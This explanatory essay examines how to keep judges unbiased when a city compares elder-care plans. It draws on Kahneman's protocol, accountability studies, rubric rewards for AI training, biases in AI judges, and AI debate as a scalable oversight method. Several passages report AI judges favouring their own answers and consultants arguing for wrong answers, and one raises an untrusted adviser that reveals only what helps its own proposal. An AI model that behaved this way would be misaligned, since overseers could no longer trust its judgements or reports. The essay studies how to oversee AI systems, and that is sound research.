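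The instructor may have smiled more in the warm interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both recordings to 34 other students with the sound off. The difference in ratings of his looks and mannerisms almost disappeared. Removing the sound worked as a kind of blinding, because these students couldn't hear what had made the others like or dislike him. It couldn't show whether his accent differed between the interviews, and the accent might really have been softer when he was friendly.

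Most of the students asked whether their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings said it hadn't. Those who saw the cold lecturer tended to get the effect backwards, believing that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Some still denied the effect when interviewed afterwards. So a city learns little by asking its overseers whether their overall impression of a plan affected its score for health.

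### The mediating assessments protocol

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman designed a procedure to counter this problem on company boards with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, and they described it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019). The board rates each important aspect of a choice, in what is called a mediating assessment, before it judges the whole. The protocol works as follows for a company that may buy a competitor.

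1. The board names a handful of aspects in advance, such as expected savings or the quality of the other firm's managers.
2. A team gathers the facts on each aspect into a separate chapter. It ends the chapter with a rating of how strongly those facts favour the purchase, ignoring the other chapters and how much the topic matters.
3. The board takes the chapters in turn. Members first consider each rating individually, then discuss whether to accept or change it. Nobody comments on the purchase as a whole.
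4. When every aspect has a rating, the board sees them all together, discusses the purchase and votes.

The board stops early only if it finds something that settles the matter, such as fraud in the other firm's accounts. It should also start with any aspect that could rule out the plan by itself. For decisions that recur, the article recommends rating by comparison with known cases. An investor can ask whether a founder's technical skill matches that of the six best founders the firm has met, which is more precise than calling it "strong".

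Kahneman told The Washington Post, in an interview that the NZ Herald carried, that one essential purpose of the approach was "basically to delay intuition". He had tried the idea in the Israeli army in 1956, when he replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits. The average of the six scores predicted later performance better than the old ratings had. An intuitive judgement made after scoring the traits also had some value, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

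Dozens of later studies of job interviews support scoring traits separately. Much less evidence supports the full protocol. The article describes a venture capital firm whose members say the protocol saves time and led to some better investments, but it adds that measurable effects "will take years to assess".

For elder care, the city could give the health chapters of both plans to one pair of overseers and the independence chapters to another. Suppose instead that a single overseer reads everything. When the labels are visible, the overseer's attachment to city services adds 10 points to the city plan's score on each goal. Hiding the labels removes that bonus. But the city's plan opens with a moving account of a widow who can garden again, and after reading it, the overseer adds 12 points to the plan's health score. Health counts for 60% of the overall score and independence for 40%.

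| How the overseers score | Contractor: health, independence | Contractor's total | City: health, independence | City's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels visible, one reader | 90, 65 | 80 | 80, 90 | 84 |
| Labels hidden, one reader | 90, 65 | 80 | 82, 80 | 81.2 |
| Labels hidden, separate readers | 90, 65 | 80 | 70, 80 | 74 |

In this example, blinding alone doesn't change the winner. Using separate readers who can see the labels wouldn't solve the problem either, because each could add 10 points for the city.

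A city with only one overseer can have that person score both plans on health first, and on independence another day. This is weaker than using separate readers, because the overseer will remember the health chapters.

Unlike Dawes, whose evidence favoured adding up the scores with a formula, the protocol's designers advise boards against explicit weights. Their reasons are that executives reject weights as mechanical and that a good judge may notice how two aspects interact. This advice suits a board whose main problem is a hasty impression better than it suits the city, where an overseer who wants city staff to win could still re-rank the goals after seeing the separate scores. A reasonable compromise is to choose the winner by formula and allow the overseer to overrule the result only with a written reason, which the city publishes. Where the scores train an AI adviser, the formula's result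 should be final, because otherwise the overseer's final impression will become part of the reward.

### Scoring lists as rewards for AI training

AI developers came to a similar idea for a different reason. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It's harder to use for tasks with no answer key, such as giving medical advice or planning elder care. For these tasks, developers write a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should contain. They have an AI judge check each item and use the weighted result as the reward.

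Suppose a list for the elder-care adviser has three items. A draft earns 5 points for forecasting hospital admissions and giving its sources, 3 for explaining how a resident gets help at night, and 2 for letting residents choose their visiting times. A draft that meets the first and third items receives 7 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that the ordinary reward for a correct answer is a special case of this method, in which the list has only one item.

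In its first version, *Rubrics as Rewards* reported a relative improvement of up to 28% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, over training on a single overall mark. HealthBench itself grades with scoring lists, so part of the gain may come from training on the same kind of grading. The best results came from letting the AI judge read the whole list and then choose one overall mark, which worked somewhat better than adding up separate verdicts. Like Kahneman's interviewers, the judge may have noticed something useful that the list left out, but nobody can tell from a single mark whether it did or whether it just favored a certain kind of answer.

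Scoring lists can also help where a computer can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes lists that penalise faulty reasoning in a mathematical solution even when the final answer is correct. It also reports that one team got better results by combining checkable rewards with scoring lists than by using either alone.

How much protection a list gives depends on how its items are worded. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, requires that each item be clear, test only one thing, be measurable, and not depend on any other item. "A caring and well-run service" breaks at least the first two rules. "Builds on the experience of municipal staff" might pass all four, but it puts the attachment back into the reward. Whoever writes the list should therefore work from the city's recorded goals, without seeing any drafts.

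### Whether AI judges keep the criteria apart

A list of ten items gives ten independent verdicts only if the judge assesses each item on its own. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found early signs that language models don't do this. They damaged texts in 18 ways, each meant to lower a particular quality, and concluded that the models confused one quality with another.

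*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) kept the answer fixed and varied the other items in the rubric. On medical conversations, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on about 89% of items whether it judged them alone or together. Because the rubrics were long, only 36% of conversations kept the same verdict on every item. Chance variation can't explain this, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same task.

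In one example, a smaller model scored an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for factual support when it judged that quality alone. When it also judged comprehension and readability, the score for factual support fell to 2 and the one for comprehension rose from 3 to 4. The halo effect would have pulled the scores together, so interference between items has other causes too.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested for the halo effect in AI judges that marked student essays on five skills. He measured how far a judge's five marks rose and fell together after allowing for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness, with zero meaning no halo. Marking each skill in a separate request cut the median across six cheap models from 0.31 to 0.16, and the value fell in five of the six. Sunkavalli added this test after seeing his main results, and it needs repeating.

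Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that AI judges show a stronger halo effect than trained people. On one set of essays, the AI judges' median halo was 0.19, while two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. An earlier comparison, in which people and models marked different essays, had suggested that the effect was stronger in the models, and he considers the question open.

Verdicts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The study of interference also compared four models' verdicts with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1. Two models agreed with it slightly more when they judged items alone, and the other two when they judged items together. Reading related items together may sometimes supply useful context.

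Judging each item in a separate request also doesn't remove mistakes about that item. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected about 5,000 verdicts from three recent AI judges, which worked both one item at a time and with the whole list in view. Either way, the judges agreed with one another more than with people on graded items. On one set of chatbot replies, judges working one item at a time matched the human mark exactly between 39% and 55% of the time. A rule that always gave the same answer would have matched it 60% of the time. Unwritten habits among the human raters may explain part of the gap.

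Even good scores for each goal are of little use if the judge ignores them when it picks a winner. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports earlier measurements of how much of a judge's overall verdict its separate scores explain when they are weighted to fit the verdict as closely as possible. The share ranged from 74% for GPT-4o-mini to 10% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Those models are old, but the test is easy to repeat on new ones. A developer can avoid the problem by using a formula to compute the total from the separate scores.

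The formula needs weights, and an AI judge that has none may pick a winner anyway. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open models exact scores for pairs of answers. The models judged every pair correctly when one answer was at least as good on every criterion or the two were equal. In 1,345 other cases, each answer was better on some criterion and the instructions didn't specify which criteria mattered more, so neither answer could win. The models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of these cases. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the order was swapped, that answer led on more criteria, although the instructions expressly forbade deciding that way.

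The elder-care plans conflict in this way because the contractor's plan scores higher on health and the city's scores higher on independence. Suppose the city adds cost as a third goal, and its own plan is €5 a year cheaper per resident. A judge with no weights for the goals would probably choose the city's plan by two goals to one, even though the contractor's is 20 points ahead on health. An adviser trained on such verdicts would learn to win narrowly on many small goals and give up the large one.

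## Choosing who judges and what they must answer for

Even with hidden labels and separate scores, the city has to decide who the overseers should be and who will question them afterwards. The usual candidates for overseer are elected councillors, residents, civil servants and, increasingly, an AI judge. Requiring overseers to give written reasons, which seems an obvious precaution, made experienced politicians in Denmark more biased.

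### Asking for reasons

Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, showed 889 Danish city councillors and 2,109 members of the public a table comparing two suppliers of elder care. Like the Danish tables about schools and roads, it gave counts instead of percentages. One supplier had satisfied 83% of its users and the other 75%. The councillors apparently answered in the same 2014 survey that produced the earlier results, so this is not an independent replication of them.

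Again, people's views clearly affected their answers only when the suppliers were labelled municipal and private. Another group saw the same labels but was told before answering that they would have to defend their answer, in up to three lines, to someone who thought the other supplier was better. The table below shows the predicted share of correct answers among people with the strongest views.

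| | Evidence suits their views | Evidence contradicts their views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no reasons required | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Councillors, reasons required | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Public, no reasons required | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Public, reasons required | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

Having to give reasons made councillors rely more on their existing attitudes and the public rely less on theirs. The change was statistically significant among councillors but weaker among the public (p = 0.09). The difference between the two groups' reactions was significant.

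Councillors who gave no reasons were more accurate than members of the public who did, by about the same margin whichever way the evidence pointed, so these results do not show that the public are better overseers. Requiring councillors to give reasons removed their advantage on evidence they disliked.

In a separate experiment, Christensen and Moynihan measured effort by putting ten results for a public and a private school behind boxes on a screen, which 718 councillors and 1,063 members of the public clicked to read. Councillors who had to give reasons kept the boxes open for 29.3 seconds on average, compared with 24.3 seconds for those who didn't. For the public, the averages were 16.5 and 14.4 seconds. The councillors took the requirement seriously, but the extra effort may have gone into building a case. A city will therefore learn little about how fair its overseers are by logging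 how long they spend on each plan.

Experience in office fits the data better than political interest as an explanation for the councillors' different reaction. The requirement had no effect on councillors first elected a year earlier, who made up 39% of the sample, and a strong effect on those who had served for at least five years. If people with strong political interests reacted this way in any job, the most politically interested members of the public should have done so too, but they accounted for most of the public's improvement. Voters punish politicians who seem to change their minds, and Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn to treat a request for reasons as a request to defend their side.

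The written answers also support this. Experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them, and more often wrote about local conditions, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't. These comparisons were exploratory, and people who have won several elections may differ from newcomers in other ways. The instructions also asked people to persuade an opponent, which is part of a politician's job. Asking for the strongest point against their own answer might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test this.

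### When having to answer to someone helps

Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify a judgement accountability. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments on its effects, published between 1970 and 2016. Philip Tetlock, who ran many of the best-known ones, said in an interview with Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, respect the audience, don't know its views, and have no earlier statement or action to defend.

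*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested several of these conditions on 325 people, who gave their views on four disputed policies, including the death penalty. Some were promised anonymity. Others expected to justify their views to a stranger whose politics they either did not know or knew to be liberal or conservative. About half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the rest afterwards.

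Trained scorers then rated the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who flatly condemned the death penalty scored 1, while someone torn between disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Expected audience | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
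| A stranger with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Having to answer to an audience whose politics they did not know made people consider more sides of a question, but only if they had not yet taken a position. If they had already taken one, having to answer for it made their thinking simpler. People who knew the audience's politics and had not yet taken a position shifted their views towards the audience's. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, they averaged 5.49 with a liberal audience, 4.37 with a conservative one and 4.80 when they expected no audience.

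The Danish councillors resemble the people in the right-hand column. They knew in advance that they would have to give reasons, but many had presumably spent years defending a position on public provision. They also could not please their audience by agreeing with it, because that audience was an imagined opponent who always preferred the other supplier.

Complex thinking isn't always accurate, though. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that accountable people let irrelevant details weaken their predictions more than other people did. An overseer who expects questions may feel obliged to consider everything in a plan, including irrelevant details like the story about the widow's garden.

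Answering to an audience can also introduce a bias that the overseer doesn't personally hold. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and those who were accountable to constituencies sometimes stressed information their constituencies would accept over the most accurate information. A civil servant with no opinion about contractors may therefore mark them down if she knows that most of the council dislikes them.

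For the elder-care plans, the city could tell its overseers at the start that a reviewer from another town will question them about their scores. The reviewer should know the subject well enough to earn their respect and should have said nothing in public about outsourcing. The overseers should not name a favourite, even informally, until they finish scoring.

The city can follow this advice and still be required to record its goals and weights early. Recording them is also a commitment, but someone who commits to a weight of 60% on health hasn't named a winner, so they can defend the weight without defending a provider. The danger comes later, if someone finds a real mistake in the list and its author feels obliged to stand by it. Having one person write the weights and another propose corrections may help.

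The reviewer also has to know what people should answer for. Under process accountability, they answer for how they reached a judgement, and under outcome accountability, for whether it was right. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, weigh the two for intelligence agencies, which face a similar choice. Outcomes depend partly on luck, and people find ways to manipulate how they are measured. When division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, they changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services to make the figures rise. Forecasters could likewise improve their scores by choosing easy questions.

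Checking the process can turn into paperwork if overseers put their effort into making their judgements look careful on the page. In a forecasting study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people who had to answer for both process and outcome were more accurate than those who answered only for process. They also shared knowledge better than those who answered only for outcomes. The city can hold overseers accountable for both by having the reviewer question how they read each plan and having someone else score their forecasts over several years.

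### Paying for accuracy

Paying people for correct answers might reduce bias where questioning them fails. American Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions about politics, such as how the economy did under a particular president. In 2015, two teams of political scientists, one led by John Bullock and the other by Markus Prior, reported that paying for correct answers narrowed this gap considerably. Evidently, some people had been answering in support of their party even though they knew better, or at least knew that they weren't sure.

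Payment should therefore help most with an overseer who understands that the contractor did well but won't say so. It should help less with one who has sincerely misread the table, which may be why several studies Kunda reviewed found no benefit from paying people.

The amount also matters. Suppose the city pays a forecaster €100 minus €100 times the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the contractor has a 70% chance of success can expect the following.

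| Stated probability | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| 70% | €79 |
| 60% | €78 |
| 50% | €75 |
| 30% | €63 |

An honest forecast has the highest expected payment, but understating the contractor's chances by 10 percentage points costs only €1 on average, because the expected loss grows with the square of the distortion. Someone who has campaigned against outsourcing for years would gladly pay that. Raising the stake from €100 to €10,000 would raise the cost to €100, which is still not much for someone with a strong attachment. Payments of this kind deter large lies better than small ones. A lie that stops the city from hiring the contractor costs nothing, because nobody can then score the forecast.

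A city can't pay overseers for making correct value judgements, because no later result shows whether those judgements were right, but it can pay them for interpreting existing results correctly if someone else works out the answers.

### Professionals and their colleagues

Civil servants don't stand for election, and their codes of conduct require impartiality. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested how well these conditions keep staff impartial, in a survey of 2,878 staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), then the British ministry for foreign aid. Staff saw the same kind of table as in the American experiment on skin cream and handguns. In one version the figures were about a skin cream, and in the other about whether raising the minimum wage had raised or lowered the incomes of the poorest 40%.

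The two tables contained identical numbers, but 65% of people read the skin cream table correctly and only 45% read the minimum wage table correctly. Guessing would have produced 50%, so the political version apparently led more people to settle for the hasty, wrong reading.

The staff's views on inequality explain part of this. Those who most wanted equal incomes were 6 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to answer correctly when the data showed that minimum wages hurt the poor. Those who most favoured unequal incomes were 7 points less likely to do so when the data showed the opposite. Neither group's views affected how they read the skin cream table.

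The difference from one end of the scale to the other is about 13 or 14 points, compared with 35 for the Danish councillors. This is some evidence in favour of civil servants, but the two figures come from different experiments. Banuri and colleagues also asked about inequality in general rather than the minimum wage, which probably made the bias look smaller than it was. Staff with economics degrees were more accurate on both tables, but their accuracy fell about as much as other people's when the subject became political.

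Most public bodies try to catch such errors by having colleagues discuss each other's work. At a retreat for DfID economists, 81 people answered the minimum wage question alone in the morning. In the afternoon the researchers randomly paired people who had seen the same version, and 39 pairs discussed it and answered again. Accuracy was 12% higher. Practice may explain the increase, because everyone had seen the question before and no group repeated it alone.

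Discussion did not reduce a different kind of bias. The same economists chose between a safe and a risky treatment for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. Half read that the safe treatment would save 4,000 people, and half that 8,000 would die. People took the risk more often when they read about deaths. Banuri and colleagues suspect that discussion helps when one person can point out the right answer to the other, but that partners merely combine their preferences when the choice depends on those.

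The overseers of the elder-care plans could therefore benefit from discussing which provider's clients had fewer hospital admissions per person, but would probably gain less from discussing whether accountability to voters is worth 10 points. They should not pick their own discussion partners, since Banuri and colleagues observe that policy staff are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers. The clerk should assign the pairs, preferably matching people who disagree about contractors, and collect each person's score before they talk.

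### Whether an AI judge is freer of attachment

Constant supervision of this kind is tiring. The Mendoza School of Business describes work on accountability by Brittany Solomon, a management researcher who doubts that employees can consistently suppress their biases. She suggests automating the decisions that suffer most from them. A language model has no office to lose or past statements to defend, but it may have picked up biases from the writing of people who do.

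*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports the clearest test of how a stated author affects an AI judge's ratings. Four models, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral, each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 disputed topics. All four then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements, once with no author named and nine times with different stated authors, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

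With no author named, average agreement was mostly above 90%, whichever model had written the text. Attributing the same texts to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, the Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, about 6%. On international politics its agreement fell by 24%, compared with 14% for Grok 2 and under 3% for o3-mini. In one case, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle.

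These ratings measure agreement with opinions, and a judge might be more consistent when reading hospital admissions. The models are also several generations old. But the size of the effect varied so much between models and topics that a developer can't assume a new judge is free of it. On health systems, a subject close to elder care, o3-mini wrote statements in favour of public funding combined with private innovation, while Grok 2 and Mistral wrote statements in favour of a single public payer. An AI judge can therefore lean towards one side of the question that divides the city's overseers.

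A model may also favour its own work, which would matter if the city used the same model to draft plans and to judge them against plans that people had written. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a good model may rate its answers highly because they are good, so it compares the model's scores with those of outside judges. *UDA* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings on one benchmark.

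*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found another problem with such figures. A judge that got a question wrong may not know enough to recognise the better answer, and so will choose its own fairly often by guessing. The researchers took cases where the judge's own answer was worse, replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model, and asked the judge again. They counted only the difference between the two results as favouritism.

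They repeated four earlier sets of experiments this way, with 16 models, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. The results for the Qwen 2.5 family of models on a test of general helpfulness show why the correction matters.

| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's equally poor answer |
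|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge looked the most biased, but its choices were close to random. The largest judge had the weakest tendency to choose its own answers when they were worse, but more than half of that tendency was real favouritism. These results come from one model family and one test, on which other AI models decided which answer was better, so they may not hold elsewhere. They do suggest that a city needs a judge that comes from a different model family than its adviser and is good enough at the task to tell a strong plan from a weak one, since a weak judge from another family would still be guessing.

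Developers can also create an attachment by accident. A city that wants its AI judge to represent residents might instruct it to answer as a left-wing or right-wing voter. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models personas like these and had them rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to support real political messages. The personas pushed the ratings further apart, especially for messages that used persuasion techniques.

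This shows partisan taste more than motivated reasoning, because supporting a slogan is different from misreading a table. Another paper makes the stronger claim in its title, *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning*. Training that rewarded a judge for reaching a particular conclusion could produce a similar effect without a persona. A city that wants its residents' values represented can put those values into the weights and give the judge no political persona.

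### Matching the overseer to the task

The work of judging the elder-care plans divides into tasks that suit different people.

| Task | Overseer | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals, limits and weights | Elected councillors | Before any plan arrives, and in public |
| Describing what good care is like | Residents and their families | A wide sample, with reasons |
| Reading results and making forecasts | Civil servants or outside experts | Labels hidden, individual scores first, questions from a reviewer with unknown views |
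| Rating thousands of drafts to train the adviser | An AI judge | No author or persona, a different model family from the adviser's, regular checks by people |

Councillors belong at the top of this table because voters chose them to decide what the city should value. In that role, they can legitimately favour public provision, as long as they declare it as a goal or a limit. They are a poor choice for judging a contractor's results in public, particularly if they have been in office for a long time. If a small city has nobody else, it should hide the labels and let them score in private before anyone asks for their reasons.

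Residents know things that no performance table contains, such as whether they feel independent when a carer arrives at a different time each day. Asking them for reasons seems to do no harm and may help. But they were the least accurate readers of the Danish table, so they should not have to calculate satisfaction rates.

The Danish participants went wrong on a division. A spreadsheet can turn counts into percentages without anyone's opinion of the contractors affecting the result. The city should automate such steps before it considers automating the judgement.

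An AI judge is hard to replace for the last task, because no panel of people can read every draft in a long training run. It also has an advantage over human overseers because it can rate the same text under different labels with no memory of the other versions. Germani and Spitale could do this with ten labels, whereas a civil servant who reads the contractor's plan on Monday and the same plan under the city's name on Tuesday will notice. But any bias in a single AI judge affects every rating it gives, while a dozen civil servants may have different biases. If the city can afford it, it should have people who disagree with one another about contractors rescore a random sample of the drafts.

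## Having AI systems argue both sides before the overseer

Even with hidden labels and separate scores, the overseer still has to evaluate the plans without help. Someone reading two hundred pages on elder care may miss a misleading figure. An AI system could point it out, but a system the city does not fully trust might point out only what helps its own proposal. Debate addresses this by giving the overseer two AI systems that argue for opposite answers.

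### How debate and consultancy work

In most experiments a debate runs as follows.

1. The researchers pick a question with two possible answers, such as which provider's residents had fewer hospital admissions per person.
2. The judge chooses an answer and says how confident they are.
3. Two AI systems, often copies of one model, each receive one answer to defend.
4. Each writes a short opening argument. In a simultaneous debate, neither sees the other's argument before finishing its own. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's argument before replying.
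5. They answer each other, usually for two more rounds. In some experiments the judge can ask questions.
6. The judge chooses again and gives a new confidence rating.

In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge questions it. Researchers usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant does no better than chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday use of AI has the same structure, because one person must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

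Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. A debater earns a reward for winning, so it gains by exposing its opponent's mistakes. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Suppose the debater for the city plan says that the contractor did worse, with 120 hospital admissions against the city's 90. The opponent can reply in one sentence that the contractor looked after 1,000 people and the city 600, so the contractor had 12 admissions per hundred residents and the city had 15. The first debater must then change the subject or make another false claim, which the opponent can also attack. If judges notice such replies, honest argument becomes the best way to win, and training will favour it. Under consultancy, the judge would have to think to ask how many residents each provider had.

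This works only if the opponent finds the flaw and the judge recognises it as one. A supporter of city services might understand the reply and still decide that the contractor's residents seemed sicker. The experiments on judges who start with a view mostly concern whether the judge recognises the flaw.

### Whether debate corrects people who start out wrong

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. They judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, could cite reference sources, and answered the judges' questions over three rounds. There were 448 debate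 sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, though the gap among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The paper's summary presents these gaps as improvements, but debate raised each group's accuracy by about 7 points.

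Judges also had a better sense of how sure they should be after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score after debate was 0.231, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. After consultancy it was 0.335, considerably worse.

Before hearing any arguments, though, the mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate. The sceptics disagreed with the scientific consensus in general, but this hardly affected their answers on these claims, so debate had little measurable bias to remove in this experiment.

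Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose questions on which a general belief misleads people. In one case, participants first said whether they thought anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose whether the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights or had only funded research and given up. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second answer, which is false. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words, and answered again.

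The study included 507 people in five set-ups, so its main results come from much smaller groups. Among the 92 who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). After debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched from right to wrong. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet people's average confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

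Accuracy among people who began with the false general belief rose from 20% to 44%. The change is large but not statistically significant for a group of 45, and these people were still less accurate than a coin toss.

The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, partly because fewer of its members held the correct general belief, so it had more room to improve. After the arguments it was 9 points ahead, but groups of this size would differ by that much by chance about one time in four. The number of people who changed their minds in each direction is better evidence for debate than the final scores.

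Carro and colleagues also chose unfamiliar topics, such as supersonic aircraft, on which people's beliefs would be weak. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that firm beliefs are harder to correct. Among judges who were wrong but very confident, a third found the right answer after a debate, compared with 62% of those who were wrong and unsure. Consultancy corrected 42% of the very confident ones, but the difference from debate could be due to chance. Debate did better mainly at keeping people from abandoning correct answers. Among very confident judges who started out right, 13% abandoned the correct answer after a debate, compared with 27% after consultancy.

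This protection could still help the city. An overseer who has read the hospital figures correctly needs some defence against an adviser that argues well for the wrong plan. But an overseer who is certain that contractors neglect people may need more than an opposing argument.

### How good the lone adviser is

Consultancy does badly in these experiments partly because the consultant is wrong half the time. The counts that Rahman and colleagues published show how much this matters. Judges chose correctly in 84% of sessions with a consultant who argued for the right answer, and in 37% of sessions with one who argued for the wrong answer. If *p* is the share of questions on which the consultant is right, and judges react to it in the same way, then:

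*judges' accuracy = 0.84 × p + 0.37 × (1 − p)*

At *p* = 0.5 this gives about 60%, as in the table. At *p* = 0.75 it gives 72%, slightly more than the 70% that judges reached after a debate. Debate therefore loses its advantage in average accuracy once the lone adviser is right about 70% of the time, and current models are right more often than that on many questions.

A fairer comparison is open consultancy, in which the AI system chooses which answer to defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check such an adviser in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received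 a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so after weeks of work they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. Their written explanations suggest this happened because many looked for something that contradicted the answer, found nothing, and took this as confirmation. An overseer who checks an adviser's forecast about falls could easily do the same.

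Recchia and colleagues also re-examined one of the more encouraging earlier results, a 2022 report by Samuel Bowman and colleagues that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who answered wrongly (4.5 against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Many participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't.

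That strategy can produce good scores without any oversight. A person who knows 40% of the answers, and accepts the rest from a model that gets 70% of those right, will score 82% without catching any of the model's mistakes. Once the model knows everything that the person knows, the strategy gives the same result as accepting all of the model's answers. The length of the conversations is only indirect evidence, because hard questions also take longer to discuss. But the pattern did not appear in a second set of questions, which were about long stories that people had no time to finish. They would rarely have known those answers themselves.

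A small experiment by the same team came closer to debate. In it, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions, and half of them also read one AI-written argument for each answer. This was not a debate, because neither argument replied to the other. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model on its own. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten a leading model that chose its own answer.

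This doesn't make a single adviser the better choice. The city needs a method that works when the adviser is wrong, and people with a wrong consultant were right only 37% of the time. Average accuracy on ordinary questions can hide this weakness.

### Voting and discussion after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges would do better than one. They took people who had read the same debate and afterwards combined their answers in 72 groups of three, whose members never met. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Majority voting thus enlarged the improvement from 13 points for individual members to 19.4 points for groups.

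Weighting each vote by the person's confidence worked slightly better, with a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. Under this rule, one person who is 90% sure outvotes two who are each 40% sure. In these debates, answers that people gave with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all answers. A city should be careful about copying the rule, because an overseer with a strong attachment may also be the most confident.

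Voting helped less when the voters shared a mistake. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time in groups where most members began with the true general belief, but 44% of the time in groups where most began with the false one.

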